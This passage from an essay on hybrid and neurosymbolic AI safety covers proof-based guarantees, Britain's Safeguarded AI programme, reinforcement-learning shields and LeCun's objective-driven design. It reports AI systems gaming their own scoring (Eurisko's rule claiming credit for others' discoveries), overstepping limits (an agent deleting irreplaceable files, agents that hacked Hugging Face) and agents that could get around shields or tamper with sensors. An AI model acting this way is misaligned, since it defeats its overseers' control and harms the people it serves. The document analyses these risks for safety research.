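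The proponents reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should aim for, and that AI can help people write and criticise specifications. They also argue that it is often easier to specify what a whole system must do than what each part must do. This last point is the most convincing. Nobody can define "pedestrian" as a pattern of pixels, but "the car does not hit anyone" is fairly clear. The point helps much less with a general-purpose assistant, whose possible harms include bad medical advice, manipulation and crimes that nobody has thought of yet.

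Another objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the AI provably meets its specification for n steps according to the model, then the probability that it does so in reality is at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an error rate ε of one in a million, a system that takes 1,000 steps has a guarantee of about 99.9%, but this falls to 37% if the error rate is one in 1,000. Because the guarantee weakens with each step, an agent that runs for months would need an extraordinarily accurate model, and somebody would have to estimate ε.

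People are especially hard to predict, so the proponents suggest that the model should allow for a whole range of human behaviour and the verifier should cover all of it. A car's model might allow for a pedestrian moving in any direction at up to 10 km/h. This makes the guarantee much more credible, but the car may have to drive very slowly along every busy street because anyone on the pavement might step out at any moment.

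They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, an accurate enough model of the world must be possible. That may be true but not much help, because the AI's own model might be unreadable, and people might not be able to build a readable one until after the dangerous AI existed. The verifier's model also has to cover every way of causing harm, while an attacker's only has to be right about one plan that works.

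Other critics doubt that proofs about physical systems can ever be secure. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suspects that any AI with a proof of long-term safety would need too much computing power to build, and that the proof might become irrelevant the next time physicists revise their theories. The second worry seems minor because, as Dalrymple and colleagues reply, current physics is extremely accurate under ordinary conditions. They concede a more practical problem, which is that we can't tell from the laws of physics alone whether a molecule is poisonous, since that depends on detailed facts about human cells. Tegmark and Omohundro list other unsolved problems, including how to prove that sensors give accurate readings and that a device would detect every physically possible form of tampering.

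### What became of Britain's programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to test these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple. It planned to build "gatekeepers", which would let AI act in areas such as energy grids or clinical trials only after checking its output against a world model and a specification. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade others to deploy powerful AI only in this way.

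In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the programme's £18 million machine-learning project. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that leading AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later dropped the next round of funding for applications in physical systems. An update on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* overview page says that progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can get the same abilities without it.

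Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, published a new plan in May 2026. She says timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. It is developing open-source tools that would let large numbers of AI agents write models, specifications and proofs, starting with cybersecurity. On the funding page of *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA invites teams to build security software whose most important properties have machine-checked proofs, which a separate team of testers will then attack. Theoretical work also continues, and ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active projects at Oxford on certifying AI agents in the world and at Birmingham on certificates for temporal logic.

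The programme is due to end in late 2027. ARIA changed course because of the speed of AI progress and the lack of international agreement, not because it had discovered that the mathematics could not work. But the change makes the programme unlikely to test whether a gatekeeper could control a capable AI in a complicated physical setting, which was the test that mattered most for this debate.

### Exact theorems and inexact harms

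Proof checking can establish that a result is correct when the specification is exact, as it can be in mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof, and a small trusted program then checks every step. In Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, a neural network suggests steps and Lean verifies them. Chiatti and colleagues point out that AlphaProof cannot explain why it proposes a particular intermediate result. This does not affect correctness, because Lean accepts only valid proofs.

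AI has since used this method on much harder problems. *The Mathocalypse*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous conjecture about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. OpenAI released the proof in October 2026, along with a version for Lean. These results strongly support one part of Tegmark and Omohundro's case, that people can safely rely on a proof from an AI they neither understand nor trust. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the theorem they care about, but that is usually far easier than checking the proof.

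Software is a slightly harder case. Suppose engineers ask an AI for a program that sorts a list, and specify only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets the specification, because an empty list is never out of order. The engineers also have to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Dalrymple says in the ARIA interview that a proof checker is much harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests, since the proof has to cover every case. But a checker can't detect a missing requirement, and an AI that searches hard for the easiest proof may well find the gap.

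Some tasks come with a nearly complete specification. When an AI translates an old program into a newer language, the old program defines what the new one should do, although a translation proved to match it will also reproduce its mistakes. "Nobody can log in without valid credentials" is also easy to state exactly, which helps explain why ARIA started with cybersecurity. Physical devices are harder to specify. Engineers might be able to prove that a DNA synthesiser will never make any sequence on a list of known pathogens, which would be valuable, but someone could still order a dangerous sequence that is missing from the list.

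Better AI provers alone will not provide the missing specification for an assistant that must not deceive or manipulate people. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, and part of the programme's budget is for tools that help people examine them. These tools would search for hidden assumptions and show users unusual cases that satisfy the specification, so that people can decide whether it matches what they meant.

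## Do controlled comparisons show hybrids behaving more safely?

In simulated games and driving tasks, agents with a shield usually break far fewer safety rules than similar agents without one, often with little or no loss of reward. This is the best experimental evidence that a hybrid can be safer. But the shields usually had information that the unshielded agents lacked. Some of the most widely discussed hybrid successes, in robotics and question answering, are also improvements in competence rather than safety.

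### Learning rules instead of weights

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a form of machine learning that produces a logic program instead of a set of weights, so it allows an unusually direct comparison with deep learning. A user supplies examples of what is true and false, plus some background knowledge. If the background lists who is whose parent, and the examples include several grandparents and their grandchildren, the software might find this rule:

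grandparent(X, Z) ← parent(X, Y) ∧ parent(Y, Z)

X is Z's grandparent if X is a parent of some Y who is a parent of Z. The table compares the two approaches as of 2021 on six properties that matter for safety.

| Property | ILP | Deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Users can add a requirement to the background knowledge | Most methods only penalise violations during training |
| Robustness | Renaming symbols changes nothing, but reversing one example can change the whole program | Small changes often have no effect, unless an adversary chooses them |
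| Control over what it learns | Users can limit the length and form of the program | Engineers choose the network's structure but poorly understand which solutions training favours |
| Verification | Very hard in the worst case, often easy in practice | Very hard in the worst case; exact methods could handle only thousands of units |
| Editing | Add or delete a rule | Retrain, with little control over what else changes |
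| Interpretability | People can read each rule, though concepts that the software invents may be obscure | People need separate tools |

Verification works by contradiction, much as Cyc's reasoning does. To confirm that a learned program brakes for pedestrians, software assumes that the program does not and checks whether that assumption contradicts the program's rules.

ILP does better on most of these properties. However, versions that reason with probabilities can contradict even their background knowledge, and some requirements, especially those about vision or human values, are very hard to write in logic.

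In one study of interpretability, 16 people read a learned program and could work out how it would apply a concept they had been unable to infer themselves, although they did worse with more complex programs. This supports the claim that people can follow short logic programs, but the sample is very small, and understanding a program is easier than noticing that it will do something dangerous.

The comparison as a whole relies on how the methods work and on earlier research, rather than on accident counts. It also covers a purely symbolic method, inductive logic programming (ILP), rather than a hybrid. ILP needs data already expressed as neat symbols, and it performed far worse than neural networks on almost every task. Part of the gap may exist because fewer people worked on ILP, which had about 130 researchers worldwide when a single deep-learning laboratory had about 420. Combining ILP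 with a neural network would probably lose most of ILP's advantages, because its readable rules and proofs would not cover the network.

ILP might be more useful for writing specifications. People could label examples of safe and unsafe behaviour, use the software to generate a rule that separates them, and correct the rule before giving it to another system. That would help when people recognise unsafe behaviour but struggle to define it.

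### Crashes with and without a shield

Researchers do count accidents in reinforcement learning experiments, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. In one experiment beyond the water tank, Alshiekh and colleagues trained a simulated car, with and without a shield, to drive clockwise around a block without hitting a wall. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of the experiment, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster.

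Another experiment used the Atari game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield prevented every violation without changing the agent's performance. But the agent received only the screen image, whereas the shield got information such as the depth and oxygen level directly from the simulator. The experiment therefore shows that a learner commits fewer violations with a perfectly informed supervisor, which is useful but not very surprising.

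A fixed shield can be needlessly cautious. In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) introduced Revel, a system whose shield improves along with the agent. Revel trains the network with a shield in place, then computes a new shield that imitates the network as closely as possible while remaining provably safe, and repeats. They compared Revel with two purely neural methods on ten control tasks. One penalized the agent for each safety violation, and the other used a training method designed to keep violations low. The table gives the average number of violations per training run on five of the tasks.

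| Task | Network with a penalty | Network trained to limit violations |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 4 | 673 |
| Pendulum | 92.4 | 9,906 |
| Car racing | 4,956.2 | 22.4 |
| Noisy road | 1,130.4 | 8,526.4 |
| Road | 0 | 0 |

Each neural method broke the rules on eight of the ten tasks, and neither was consistently safer than the other. Revel is proven never to break the rules. It performed about as well as or better than the penalised network on seven tasks, and only slightly worse on two.

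However, computing the shields took an average of 87% of Revel's time on eight of the tasks. On one of the road tasks, it took about seven hours, compared with 16 minutes for training the network.

Revel's proof assumes that a hand-built model of each task's physics is correct, and neither neural method had such a model. A person also had to write the initial shield. Still, engineers could not have obtained the same guarantee by verifying the networks directly, because the best tools of the time failed to verify any network from these tasks within half an hour.

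These counts include mistakes from early in training, when an unshielded agent has not yet learned what is dangerous. Nobody gets hurt in a simulator, so the finished agent's behavior matters most. There is less evidence on this, but it points the same way. When Anderson and colleagues plotted examples of the trained cruise-control agents, both neural agents crashed into the car in front, and Revel's did not.

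More recent work also suggests that penalties are less effective than shields at keeping agents safe. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeated each experiment 100 times and found that unshielded agents were generally less safe despite a strong penalty, because frequent rewards outweighed occasional penalties. The shields reduced reward when taking risks would have increased it. Reward also fell when the system first updated the shield during training, then recovered as the agent adapted.

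The benefit of shielding may shrink as agents get more data. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded experience. With small datasets, shielded agents did better than unshielded ones, both on average and in the worst 1% of outcomes, but with enough data the two performed about equally well. A shield seems to partly substitute for experience, which makes it most valuable for rare accidents that even a large dataset may barely cover. An advantage measured on a small, inexperienced agent may therefore overstate how much a shield would help one with vast training data.

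### Shields with imperfect information

A shield that knows only part of the danger can make an agent less safe. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, compared a conventional hard shield with a softer one that works with probabilities. The hard shield has to round each sensor reading to yes or no, so it treats a 40% chance of fire as no fire. The soft shield keeps the 40% and adjusts how likely the agent is to take each action:

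new probability of a = P(safe | a) × π(a) / Σ P(safe | a′) × π(a′)

Here π(a) is the probability that the network gives to action a, and the sum covers all the available actions a′. Suppose the network would accelerate with probability 0.7 and brake with probability 0.3, and the shield estimates that accelerating is 20% likely to be safe and braking 90%. The products are 0.14 and 0.27, so the car accelerates with probability 0.14/0.41, or about 34%. That is about half the original probability, but a hard shield would have prevented the car from accelerating at all. The method therefore also penalises the network during training for preferring unsafe actions.

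In three simulated games, agents with the soft shield committed about half as many violations as an unshielded agent and earned slightly more reward. However, the unshielded agent had no safety sensors, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra information. Comparing the two shields is fairer because both had the same sensors and rules, and the soft shield had about 25% fewer violations than the other.

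In the car-racing game, the hard shield caused 18% more violations than no shield, even with perfect sensors. The sensors detected the grass beside the track but not the car's momentum. An agent that relied on them completely had less opportunity to learn what they missed.

Looking further ahead makes a shield more effective but slower. In a version of Pacman, an agent whose shield looked three steps ahead instead of one committed about 30% fewer violations and earned slightly more reward. But evaluating the shield's rules took 0.66 seconds instead of 0.01. With four steps it took 27 seconds, which is far too slow for a moving car.

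Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, found a way to look ahead with less computation. Their shield learns from experience to estimate how likely a whole stretch of driving, such as "go to the next junction", is to be safe from start to finish. This catches small risks that add up over many steps, which a shield that checks one step at a time can miss.

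The new shield was tested on a simulated car in a city where pedestrians block the shortest route during school hours. On the smaller map, the car also had a 30% chance at each step of repeating its last move, to imitate momentum. The table shows how much the shield reduced violations, averaged over ten runs.

| Map | Compared with | Shield learned during training | Shield trained in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
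| Small | A penalty for violations | 79% fewer | 99% fewer |
| Small | A training limit on violations | 80% fewer | 99% fewer |
| Small | A shield that checks one step | 75% fewer | 98% fewer |
| Large | No safety measure | 87% fewer | Almost none |
| Large | A training limit on violations | 83% fewer | Almost none |

These are large improvements, and the new agents also learned to reach their destination. The figures for shields that learned during training are the fairer comparison, since shields trained in advance had extra training. On the large map, the older one-step shield also had few violations, but its agent never learned to reach the goal, and a low violation count means little unless the agent can also do the task.

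Ascari and colleagues assumed that the rules were right and the sensors perfect. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) drop the assumption of perfect sensors. One of their simulated tasks is an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line while taxiing. Engineers first test the vision network on labelled data and calculate a plausible range for each of its error rates. The shield then permits an action only if it is likely enough to be safe under all error rates within those ranges. For example, if the shield requires a 95% chance that a turn is safe and the estimated chance is between 92% and 98%, it blocks the turn.

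This method deals directly with the missed-pedestrian problem, and it improved safety over existing shields across four tasks. But it needs an exact model of how the vehicle moves. The version with a guarantee was also too slow for the largest tasks, and a faster version that could handle them has no guarantee.

All of these tests took place in simulation. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that researchers have studied the theory of shields in depth but have seldom applied them, even in reinforcement learning research. It reports only one known tool for building shields for environments that involve chance.

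### Rules about words

Engineers can enforce rules on a language model's output too, provided the rules concern the words themselves. Van den Broeck (2025), in *Symbolic Control and Alignment by Reasoning about Large Language Models*, describes a system called Ctrl-G, which adjusts the probability of each possible next word:

adjusted probability ∝ P(word | text so far) × P(rule satisfied | text so far + word)

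The language model supplies the first number, and a much simpler model estimates the second. Suppose the text must contain the phrase "gets cold" and so far reads "The soup gets". The language model gives "warm" a probability of 0.6 and "cold" 0.1. If the simpler model estimates a 5% chance that the phrase will still appear after "warm", the product for "warm" is 0.03. The product for "cold" is 0.1, because "cold" completes the phrase, so "cold" becomes more than three times as likely as "warm". If there is room for only one more word, the chance after "warm" is zero and Ctrl-G cannot choose it, which is how it guarantees that the finished text satisfies the rule.

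In one test, Ctrl-G had to edit text while including certain phrases or keeping to a certain length. It used a fairly small language model, but people rated its output higher than that of GPT-4, which is more than 100 times larger. Accuracy on school mathematics problems also improved when answers had to use every number in the question, although an answer can do this and still be wrong.

The guarantee covers harm only where particular words reliably indicate it. It would not cover GPT-3's encouragement of suicide, which used four ordinary words. Van den Broeck also reports state-of-the-art results in reducing toxic text. In that work the rule has to rely on a trained classifier's estimate of toxicity, so the system makes toxic text less likely but cannot guarantee its absence.

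Checks on outputs can also introduce errors. In *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices*, Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen (2026) added a repair step that extracted the answer from a small language model's long-winded replies. It raised accuracy on mathematical word problems from 8% to 18.7%. On yes-or-no logic questions it lowered accuracy from 64% to 36.7%, because it replaced some correct answers with stray numbers from the model's reasoning. They noticed the drop because they had the right answers to compare with, but a company that added a similar filter to a live product might miss it.

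### Better at the task, or safer?

In early 2026, a robotics experiment at Tufts University became a popular argument for hybrids. In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm play the Towers of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of blocks one at a time without putting a larger block on a smaller one. The hybrid combined a symbolic planner with trained networks for seeing and moving the blocks. They compared it with π0, a single network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. One version of π0 had to work out the moves itself, and another received a correct plan step by step. The table shows how often each succeeded over 50 test runs per task.

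| Task | Hybrid | π0 alone | π0 with correct plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving one block | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Three blocks | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four blocks, absent from training | 78% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the gap in the three-block result probably comes from how well each system handles a block, rather than from symbolic planning. The game takes seven moves. If each move succeeds independently at the rate in the first row, the hybrid should finish about 93% of its games (0.99⁷) and π0 alone about 38% (0.87⁷). Those figures are close to the actual results. Duggan and colleagues also found that most of π0's failures were inaccurate movements, not moves in the wrong order.

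The four-block game is better evidence that explicit structure helps a system adapt. It takes 15 moves, so by the same calculation π0 alone should have won about 12% of its games, but it won none. Both versions began with the opening move of the three-block game, and the version with correct plans did so even though its instructions specified a different move. This is the study's most interesting result for safety, because a network that replaces an unfamiliar order with a familiar habit would be hard to control.

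The training also differed. π0 learned from 300 recordings of full and partial games, while the hybrid learned from only 50 demonstrations of stacking, which people had labeled to show how the steps connected. The hybrid also had a separate network for locating blocks. Because the experiment compares two complete systems, it cannot show how much of the difference came from the planner.

Marcus welcomed the result as evidence for hybrids. He wrote that π0 worked fine on small versions of the puzzle, which overstates its 34% success rate. He also noted that the hybrid was built for one purpose, whereas people really want a general system.

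Other hybrids have succeeded at a wider range of tasks. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), agents recognised objects with a neural model and planned with a symbolic search. They completed between 90.3% and 99.5% of tasks in two simulated household environments. These figures don't measure safety, since a robot could break a glass while completing a task.

Sadhu and colleagues' comparison is more relevant to control, because both systems were hybrids and differed mainly in what chose the tool. In the first, a fixed program sorted questions into arithmetic, algebra, logic and word problems. It sent the first three kinds to exact solvers and the word problems to a small language model. In the second, the same language model had access to the same solvers but chose when to use them. The first system answered 98.3% of questions correctly, and the second answered 58.7%.

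About half of that gap did not come from the choice of tool. When the system with the fixed program had to keep its answers to word problems short, its score fell to 78%. The remaining 19 points came mostly from the language model failing to call the logic solver or sending badly formed requests to the algebra solver. A model may also fail to call a safety check if the check is an optional tool, so engineers should probably make such checks mandatory.

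That lesson comes from a test of 100 questions on a model small enough to run on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Larger models are likely to use tools more reliably. The four kinds of question were also so distinct that a few hand-written rules sorted them perfectly. Harmful requests to a general assistant would be much harder to recognise than arithmetic questions. Sadhu and colleagues also warn that someone could deliberately phrase a question so that the rules misclassify it.

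### Equal knowledge and equal ability

The harms in these experiments are crashes, entering forbidden areas, breaking the rules of a game and, in one case, toxic text. None measured whether an agent deceived its operators or resisted being switched off, or whether a person could use it to cause harm.

The unshielded agents also usually had less information. In the simulated city, the learned part of each agent received only its own position and whether school was in session, while the shield also detected pedestrians in neighbouring squares. A shield is arguably meant to use such knowledge directly, so this is the right comparison for an engineer deciding whether to add one to an existing agent. But to find out whether symbolic rules are safer than a network with the same information, researchers would have to give the network the shield's sensors and then count violations after training,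 among agents that do the task equally well.

Even a perfectly fair test of this kind would provide little evidence about the safety of a highly capable hybrid. The car in the simulated city has five possible actions (left, right, up, down and stop), so the shield can evaluate each one. The possible actions of an AI agent that writes code can't be listed this way. Its next action might be to run a 500-line program, and a shield would have to predict everything that program could do.

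The simulated agents also could not tamper with their sensors or shields. If a shield blocks a high-reward action, reinforcement learning rewards any behaviour that gets around the shield. An agent with access to the computer it runs on might be able to do this, and the number of pedestrians the simulated car avoided does not show whether such an agent would try.

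## Does writing a goal down make a system easier to control?

People can inspect and change a written goal more easily than one stored in a network's weights. But a written goal gives them control only if it describes what they want, including the things that are easy to leave out. Yann LeCun has proposed a design for highly capable AI in which designers would write some of the goals and make them permanent. Nobody has built a capable version, so the best evidence comes from small symbolic programs and robots whose goals anyone could read.

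### LeCun's planner

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) described a system that would plan by searching for actions that minimize a cost function. He now calls this objective-driven AI. The system would consist mostly of neural networks, so it is not a typical hybrid. But LeCun, like advocates of symbolic AI, believes that people can control a system by stating its goals explicitly.

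Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) divides the design into six modules. In a household robot that has to carry a kitchen knife to the sink, they would work like this:

1. The configurator prepares the other modules for the task.
2. The perception module estimates the current situation from the robot's sensors, such as where the knife, the sink and any people are.
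3. The actor proposes a sequence of movements.
4. The world model predicts what would happen if the robot made them.
5. The cost module gives the predicted outcome a single number for how bad it is. One part, the intrinsic cost, is fixed by the designers. The other part, the critic, is a trained network that estimates future intrinsic costs.
6. The short-term memory keeps track of situations and their costs.

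The actor revises its proposed sequence of movements until it finds the one with the lowest predicted cost. The robot then makes the first movement, and the process starts again. Engineers already use this method, called model predictive control, to control many machines.

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, separates the cost of failing at the task from the "guardrail" costs that are supposed to keep the system safe. If the planner simply adds them together, the total is:

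total cost = task cost of the final state + Σ guardrail cost of each predicted state

Suppose the robot gets a penalty of 1 point for each second it takes, and the guardrail adds 1,000 points multiplied by the chance of touching someone with the knife. Walking past a child takes 4 seconds and carries a 2% chance of contact, so the penalty is 4 + 20 = 24 points. Walking around the table takes 9 seconds with no risk, so it scores 9 penalty points and the robot goes around.

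This guardrail is stronger than a rule in a network's training loss, because the planner applies it to every decision it makes after training. But if the designers had used 100 points instead of 1,000, walking past the child would incur only 6 points and the robot would do it. They could avoid this by making the guardrail a strict limit, like a shield. Neither version helps if the world model fails to predict that the child might run, because the predicted risk is then zero. LeCun's slides list planning with inaccurate world models among the unsolved problems.

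LeCun proposed this partly because he considers language models uncontrollable. He argued that their errors compound with every word, as they do in Cyc's long chains of reasoning. If each word has a 1% chance of making the answer wrong, a 200-word answer has a 13% chance of being correct. But this calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one, and current models often notice and correct their mistakes.

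LeCun has also softened his position. In 2024 he wanted systems to be safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". The Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) quotes him as saying that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers.

LeCun's own approach is at an early stage. He left Meta in late 2025 and now runs a start-up, AMI Labs, which Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes as a $1.03 billion bet against language models. The article also reports that current models of the kind he favours are still brittle.

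### Can anyone write the fixed part?

Some of LeCun's guardrails are concrete. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* lists "Don't run people over" and a rule against swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife. Engineers could probably write rules like these if they had reliable detectors for people and knives. It is much harder to write rules for submission to humans and empathy, the two guardrails LeCun considers imperative, according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*.

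Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, points out in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that LeCun's paper covers kindness in a few sentence fragments. They suggest that the AI should find it rewarding to be with people, to receive praise and to perceive joy in those nearby, and should find human pain unpleasant. Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to build an AI that works this way.

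Byrnes had to guess how engineers would turn this into code. In his version, people watch video from the robot's camera and score each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether it is in their company, whether they are joyful, whether they are praising it and whether they are in pain. Engineers combine the scores, counting pain as negative, and train a network to predict the combined score. They then freeze the network and install it as part of the intrinsic cost.

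Byrnes imagines an AI that straps people to beds and keeps them on heroin drips, so that they deliriously thank it for continuing. With equal weights, this scene would score 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 − 1 = 39, the highest possible total. A robot that quietly cleaned an empty house would score about 3. Byrnes considers some failure of this kind likely, though he does not claim that the AI would necessarily start buying heroin.

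The heroin example is less convincing now than it was in 2023, because a current language model would easily recognise the scene as horrific and engineers could use such a model as the judge. Byrnes's more general argument still holds. The frozen judge has to score situations unlike any in its training data, and the critic has to evaluate plans unlike any the system has tried. The planner makes both problems worse because it searches for whatever scores best, including plans that score well only by mistake.

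Suppose the judge wrongly gives an excellent score to one harmful plan in every 10,000. Someone who considers five plans has about a 0.05% chance of finding such a mistake. A planner that considers a million plans will find about 100 and tend to choose one of them because their scores are so high. A judge accurate enough for ordinary use may therefore be unsafe as a planner's goal. Designers could penalise unfamiliar plans, but Byrnes thinks the obvious ways of doing so would cripple the AI's ability to learn and invent.

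The fixed part's judgments may also change over time. It would probably receive the world model's internal description of a situation rather than raw video, and the world model keeps learning. A pattern of numbers that meant "person in pain" when engineers froze the fixed part might mean something else a year later. In LeCun's paper, the configurator can also adjust the intrinsic cost so that the system behaves differently at different times. Meta AI says that researchers still have to work out how to build and train the configurator, so a learned component could end up setting how much the guardrails count.

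Byrnes still sees some value in the design's explicit structure. Even if the world model and the critic each consist of a trillion unreadable numbers, engineers know where each one is stored, what it does and how it changes, so they can intervene in ways that would be harder in a single undivided network. But he objects that engineers can know where the goal is stored without knowing what goal to put there.

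### Repairing the design along the way

Roman Leventov, who commented on drafts of Byrnes's essay, replied that a modified version of LeCun's design might be possible to align. He proposed adding an "altruism controller", a module that monitors how much each plan depends on kind motives and how much on practical ones such as saving power. Practical motives should normally dominate when a robot decides how to move its arm, and kind ones when it plans a day with people around. If a plan for the day depended unusually heavily on gaining resources, the module would make the system reconsider.

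Leventov also suggested training parts of the critic to judge whether a plan shows sound ethics, science and reasoning. Byrnes answered that he had no idea what code would do this, even if everyone agreed to accept one person's opinion of what counts as sound. The altruism controller is easier to picture and could catch some mistakes the original design would miss. But it has to tell kind motives from practical ones, so it relies on the same unsolved definition of kindness. Leventov accepted that the controller could fail and that the robot might tamper with it.

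LeCun expects engineers to solve such problems gradually. He writes in his slides that they will align AI through trial and error, testing systems in sandboxes. He compares this to how engineers made cars and airliners reliable, and argues that small mistakes may hurt some people but will not wipe out humanity. In October 2026 he said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

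Trial and error works when engineers can see a failure, survive it and correct the design. It should work well for the knife rule, because people can see when a robot swings its arm too close to someone. It is less suited to a flaw that appears only when a highly capable system gets options it never had in testing. Byrnes also worries that if researchers solve every other part of the design first, they may publish a recipe for powerful AI that doesn't care about people before anyone knows how to build AI that does.

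LeCun also compares writing guardrails to making laws, which already govern people and companies. The comparison is useful, but it suggests that the job is hard. Even though laws are public, they have loopholes that legislators can take years to close, and courts have to interpret vague wording. Most people also wouldn't commit murder even if it were legal, whereas a planner that considers only its written objectives has no such reluctance.

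In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed badly designed sandboxes. If he is right, the incident shows that a system can follow its instructions and still do something its owners never wanted. A guardrail against entering other people's computers might have prevented it, and such a rule is much easier to write than empathy, but someone would have had to think of it beforehand.

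### A planner that must not delete files

Programmers faced this problem long before language models. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) imagined a software agent whose user orders it to reduce disk use to below 90%. It does so by deleting irreplaceable documents. The title comes from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, in which the First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm.

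They gave a symbolic planner two kinds of rule. The stronger kind, "dont-disturb", takes priority over the user's orders. For example:

dont-disturb(written-to-tape(f) ∨ file(f))

The symbol ∨ means "or", and f stands for any file. If a file exists or has a backup on tape when the agent starts, at least one of these must be true after every step. Before adding an action to its plan, the planner checks each of the action's effects against each rule. Deleting "paper.tex" would break this rule if the file had no backup. The planner can then copy the file to tape first, or reject the deletion and look for another way to free up space.

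The weaker kind, "restore", makes the agent clean up after itself. An agent that uncompresses old mail to find a message has to compress the mail again afterwards. If cleaning up conflicts with the user's order, the agent follows the order.

These "dont-disturb" rules only forbid the agent from making things worse than they were at the start. Doing nothing satisfies all of them, so no set of them can be contradictory, unlike many lists of principles. They are also fast to check. For a narrow agent with a short list of things it must not touch, they are a practical way to make a written goal safer.

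But the rule about files protects only what it mentions. An agent could free up space by replacing the contents of "paper.tex" with a blank page, which would still leave a file of that name on the disk. Indirect harm is even harder to rule out, because the description of each action has to list everything the action changes. If a hospital's software depends on a file, the planner will not account for the harm that deleting it could do to patients unless someone has included that effect in the description.

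Weld and Etzioni acknowledged other gaps in their rules. The rules could not express how much damage is acceptable, such as allowing a cook to break a few eggs for an omelette but not the whole box. They also left out the half of Asimov's law that requires an agent to prevent harm. The obvious extension would make the agent enforce the rules on everyone, but it might then tidy up while a person was still working, or search for dangers instead of doing its job.

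The planner also had to have all the relevant information about its surroundings, predict the effects of its actions perfectly and be the only thing that could change the world. These assumptions are roughly true for a program running alone on a computer, but false on a busy street. Weld and Etzioni called their paper a "call to arms" and did not claim to have found the right definition of harm.

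### A rule that took the credit

Eurisko, a program that Doug Lenat built before Cyc, shows how a system can undermine its own readable goal. It invented concepts and rules of thumb in fields such as mathematics and chip design (Lenat, 1983, *EURISKO*). It stored each one as a readable list of properties, including a "worth" between 0 and 1,000 and the name of whoever or whatever had created it.

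The scores often worked as Lenat intended. In a war game about designing fleets of spaceships, Eurisko discovered that ships could carry enough armour to resist energy guns, and it lowered the guns' worth from 500 to 100. Its fleets won national tournaments in 1981 and 1982. At first Lenat was listed as the creator of every concept, but the journalist George Johnson describes how Eurisko's own rules were gradually listed as the creators of more of them.

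One rule then gained credit by adding its name to discoveries that other rules had made. Lenat wanted to reward rules that produced valuable ideas, but the program rewarded any rule whose name appeared beside one. Those had always been the same rules until this one added its name to the others' work. Lenat had designed the scoring system and could read all of it, but that did not prevent the problem.

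Making the scoring procedure unchangeable, as LeCun proposes for the intrinsic cost, would not have helped, because the rule changed only the records that the procedure used. To protect a goal, designers also have to protect everything that feeds into it. In LeCun's design, that includes the perception module and the world model, both of which learn. Byrnes gives a similar example of an AI that gets good scores by watching films of happy people. It starts editing the films and discovers that certain odd textures get absurdly high scores from the frozen scorer.

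Eurisko was too weak to do much harm this way. Lenat stored Eurisko's control code in a form it could edit, but its attempts to make meaningful changes always caused bugs, partly because it was a poor programmer. Current AI systems are far better programmers, so a similar gap in their goals could do much more harm.

### One changed line

A goal that is right may not stay right if someone else can change it. Vanderelst and Winfield demonstrated this in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016) with two small humanoid robots. One stood in for a human who had to choose between two buttons without knowing which was correct. The other knew the answer and had an explicit "ethical layer" to make it help.

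About once a second, the layer considered five actions: doing nothing, going to either button, or pointing at either button. It predicted where both robots would end up after each action and then scored the result:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

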